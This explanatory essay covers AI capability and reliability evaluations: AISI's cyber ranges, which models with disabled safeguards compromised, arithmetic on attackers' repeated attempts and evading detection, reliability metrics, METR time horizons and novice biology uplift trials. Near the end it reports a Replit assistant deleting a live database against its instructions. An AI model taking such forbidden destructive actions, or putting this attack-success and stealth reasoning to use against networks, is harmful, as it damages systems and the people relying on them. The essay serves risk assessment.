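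AISI keeps the budget small so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do, as the 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens shows. For models of the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is rough. In May, the longest task in the suite took experts 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, even on the small budget, so AISI can't tell from them where it would start to fail.

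McFadyen and colleagues separate reach, the share of tasks a model can solve, from reliability, how often it solves those tasks. To rule out lucky successes, they count a task as within reach only if the model solves it in at least two attempts. This standard makes sense for comparing generations of models but is too strict for judging misuse. A task that a model solves 10% of the time would meet it in only about 8% of sets of five attempts, yet an attacker with ten tries would have a 65% chance of solving the task at least once.

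On the shorter cyber tasks, newer models improved in both respects, and their reliability improved most on the harder tasks. This gives assessors another reason to take rare successes seriously, because later models may succeed most of the time at tasks that a current model completes only occasionally.

### A network that nobody defends

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos would be able to attack well-defended systems.

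Under the formula for campaigns that can end in detection, if p is 30% and half of all failed attempts end the campaign, the attacker eventually succeeds 46% of the time. Success would be almost certain if failures never ended the campaign. With the same detection rate, the attacker succeeds 13% of the time if p is 7%, and 79% if p is 65%. So when detection is likely, ten attempts on a range are no longer enough, and evaluators need a much better estimate of how reliable the model is.

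Even 46% may be too high, because AISI measured p on a network where nobody interfered, and real defenders could also stop an attack that was about to succeed. But many criminals don't care which company they break into, and if they lose only one target when they're detected, they can move on to the next. If p is 0.3 and the outcomes are independent, one attempt at each of ten companies as weakly defended as The Last Ones would give them a 97% chance of getting into at least one. AISI's conclusion is therefore serious, even though it covers only small, poorly defended networks.

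Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, found that part of the disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos. An early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

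Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks score the average result of a single attempt, so this lead doesn't come from picking the best of many tries. AISI's ranges are among the benchmarks that contributed most to the lead, so it doesn't independently confirm AISI's work.

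Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding unknown flaws. After its release, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations, including companies that used Mythos to check their software, rose sharply and was 262% above the 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

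Its clearer advantage was that it generally raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Defenders therefore waste less time on flaws that aren't real. It also makes repeated attempts more useful to an attacker, who needs to know which ones worked.

A few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. They are better evidence about factors the simulated network leaves out, such as whether anyone with access to the model wants to attack and whether defenders interfere.

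### Zero Energy

In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, automated protection and real-time responses to attacks. It has since delivered part of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that it completed, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones in July, failed every time.

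Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with the same 95% confidence as before, that p is above roughly 74%. In less than eight months, the best result on AISI's ranges went from three successes in ten on a weakly defended network to success every time on a hardened one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

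The models had to recover the password data of an administrator in the simulated company's research division. Citing AISI's technical report, Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Each success typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

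These results have several caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same help. Some of the range's software lacked recent security updates, and AISI had to turn off one Windows protection for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. In effect, they started with a foothold, much as models do on The Last Ones.

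Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond, so the test did not measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get caught, and the d in the detection formula remains unknown. A 15-hour attack gives a security team time to respond only if the team notices signs of it.

Other limits of the test mean that AISI may have underestimated the models. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve on these results, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from an existing foothold, to learn how much of the difficulty lies in getting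 in.

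## What measures of everyday reliability add

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, but a company couldn't decide from that result whether to let the model handle refunds. The company needs to know whether the model will treat the same request the same way tomorrow, whether it can handle a rephrased request, and how much damage it will do when it fails.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as researching a question on the web. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

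They took four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Aspect | What the metrics cover | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Same result, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness (3) | Technical faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | Faults injected with 20% probability, altered formats, five paraphrases |
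| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Another model reviews the agent's work |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and estimated their own success rates more realistically. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when an instruction was rephrased. Every model's results varied from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

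Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis for a claim about AI agents in general. On AISI's cyber tasks, newer models solved hard tasks more consistently when they had large budgets, so the pattern may not hold in every field.

### A model can become less consistent and more dangerous

Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. The score is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

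| Success rate (p) | Outcome consistency | At least one success in 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | over 99.9% |

A model that fails nine times in ten therefore counts as more consistent than one that fails seven times in ten. The researchers chose this deliberately so that the measure wouldn't depend on accuracy. But a risk assessor who looked only at consistency would be misled. When a model improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5, its consistency falls to zero, while an attacker's chance of succeeding within five attempts more than doubles.

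Two agents with the same accuracy can also suit different people. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Their consistency scores are 1 and 0.04. A business would prefer the consistent agent, because the business can learn which tasks not to give it. An attacker with five independent attempts at each task would solve 60% of them with the consistent agent and 99% with the erratic one.

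The measured scores are probably too high. With only five runs, a task whose true success rate is 50% gets an average score of 0.2 instead of 0. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, and they acknowledge that agents may be less consistent in actual use.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" to mean only that an agent does limited damage when it fails at a legitimate job, and they don't test adversarial attacks. They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

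Their separate safety score is itself an average. The researchers multiply the chance of a breach by the average severity of breaches, then subtract the result from 1. A minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor breach in 4%. To tell the two agents apart, a company needs the breakdown by severity, which the researchers also provide.

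### What a 50% time horizon leaves open

METR usually reports time horizons at a 50% success rate. In a January 2026 note, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR warned that even an exact figure would not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work people can hand over. A better model may need help less often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

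METR can't estimate a 99% horizon from its existing data. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and its original paper had only about 170 in total. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on that many would be fair evidence of a higher rate. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind the model fails in real use. They also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

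In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar objection after METR's chart put Mythos at about 16 hours. He called the 50% level arbitrary, pointed out that Mythos did much less well at 80%, and said there were no data at 95% or 99%. He argued that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI and that the chart doesn't address it.

He is right about delegating work. But 50% is a very high success rate for someone who wants to misuse a model, because they can discard the failures, at least where attempts are easy to repeat and success is easy to recognise.

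Marcus also guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These models are later than the one Marcus was writing about, so their scores don't prove his guess wrong, but low scores on this index are no longer grounds for reassurance. Fable still fell short of the professional standard on almost six projects in ten, so a client would have to check its work.

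An assessor can conclude from a high peak score that someone with similar skill, tools and computing power could get the same result from the model. The score doesn't predict what an ordinary user will get on a given day, and a low score doesn't prove that nobody could do better. A reliability score can be used to forecast how often an agent will succeed, and how badly it will fail, on similar tasks when nobody is trying to subvert it. But high reliability doesn't show that a model's goals are good. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent can be consistent, robust and realistic about its own abilities while pursuing something its user doesn't want.

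Some risks depend on reliability as well as peak capability, as Google's separate treatment of AI research already recognises.

### Attacks that have to stay hidden

A spy who wants to read a company's email for months has to avoid setting off an alarm. Suppose an AI agent takes 200 actions inside the network. If each action has an independent 1% chance of alerting the defenders, the agent has a 13% chance of staying hidden throughout. If the chance per action is 0.1%, it has an 82% chance. The agent may be able to carry out the same actions in both cases, so a test that records only whether it reached its target would not show the difference.

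Assessors of this threat need to know how often the agent completes a long operation without a noticeable mistake. AISI's results on Zero Energy don't measure this, because the range had no security team to respond. On a range with active defenders, evaluators could count alarms as Rabanser and colleagues count broken rules. But they would still need to test the most careful agent a determined attacker could build.

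### Novices who cannot check the answer

A novice may instead need reliable advice because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The best evidence comes from the laboratory trial that CSIS cited. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

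The trial ran for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

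Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling.

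The trial was too small to give a clear answer. Its designers had expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Novices did far better with AI when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate as the internet alone did, according to a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The study covered eight sets of tasks, including multiple-choice questions, written answers and programming. An obvious explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach.

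But manual skill was only part of the problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task, joining pieces of DNA. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which a model could in principle have worked out for them.

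Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong pieces and used those. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) if everyone recorded as requesting the right materials had started with a workable plan. If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

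The models often gave wrong advice, which an expert might have caught. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Unlimited attempts are much less useful to someone who keeps acting on the same bad advice. To assess the danger from novices, evaluators therefore need to know how often a model answers correctly when the question is vague or badly worded. Princeton's robustness tests measure something similar, but with paraphrases that keep the meaning of a clear instruction.

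Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The mid-2025 models were also much less robust to poor prompts. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. One of the trial's researchers explains in a February 2026 post (METR, 2026) that such a trial measures a model's maximum capability and its users' skill together. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Real attackers might have longer to learn, or use tools that other people have built on top of the model. The researcher still finds the result reassuring about the models of the time, because most experts had expected AI to help more.

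The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial that compared how much the company's Beam model and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The trial can't settle whether current models help more, because it was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

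### Accidents with agents in ordinary use

An unreliable agent can also cause harm that nobody intends. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade this. A test of the assistant's best work would not have revealed this risk.

The at-least-once formula also applies to failures. If an agent causes serious damage once in 10,000 tasks on average, a company that gives it 10,000 independent tasks has a 63% chance of at least one such accident. A short test would probably miss the problem. Five runs of τ-bench's 26 tasks, or 130 attempts, would have only about a 1.3% chance of including a failure that rare.

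Human review prevents some of these accidents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because someone checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works unsupervised. An agent that recognises when it is likely to fail could also stop and ask for help. On the GAIA benchmark, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

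Recent models break rules less often, but companies may respond by giving them more work and more authority. If the rate of serious failures per task falls to a tenth while the number of tasks grows twentyfold, the number of serious failures doubles.
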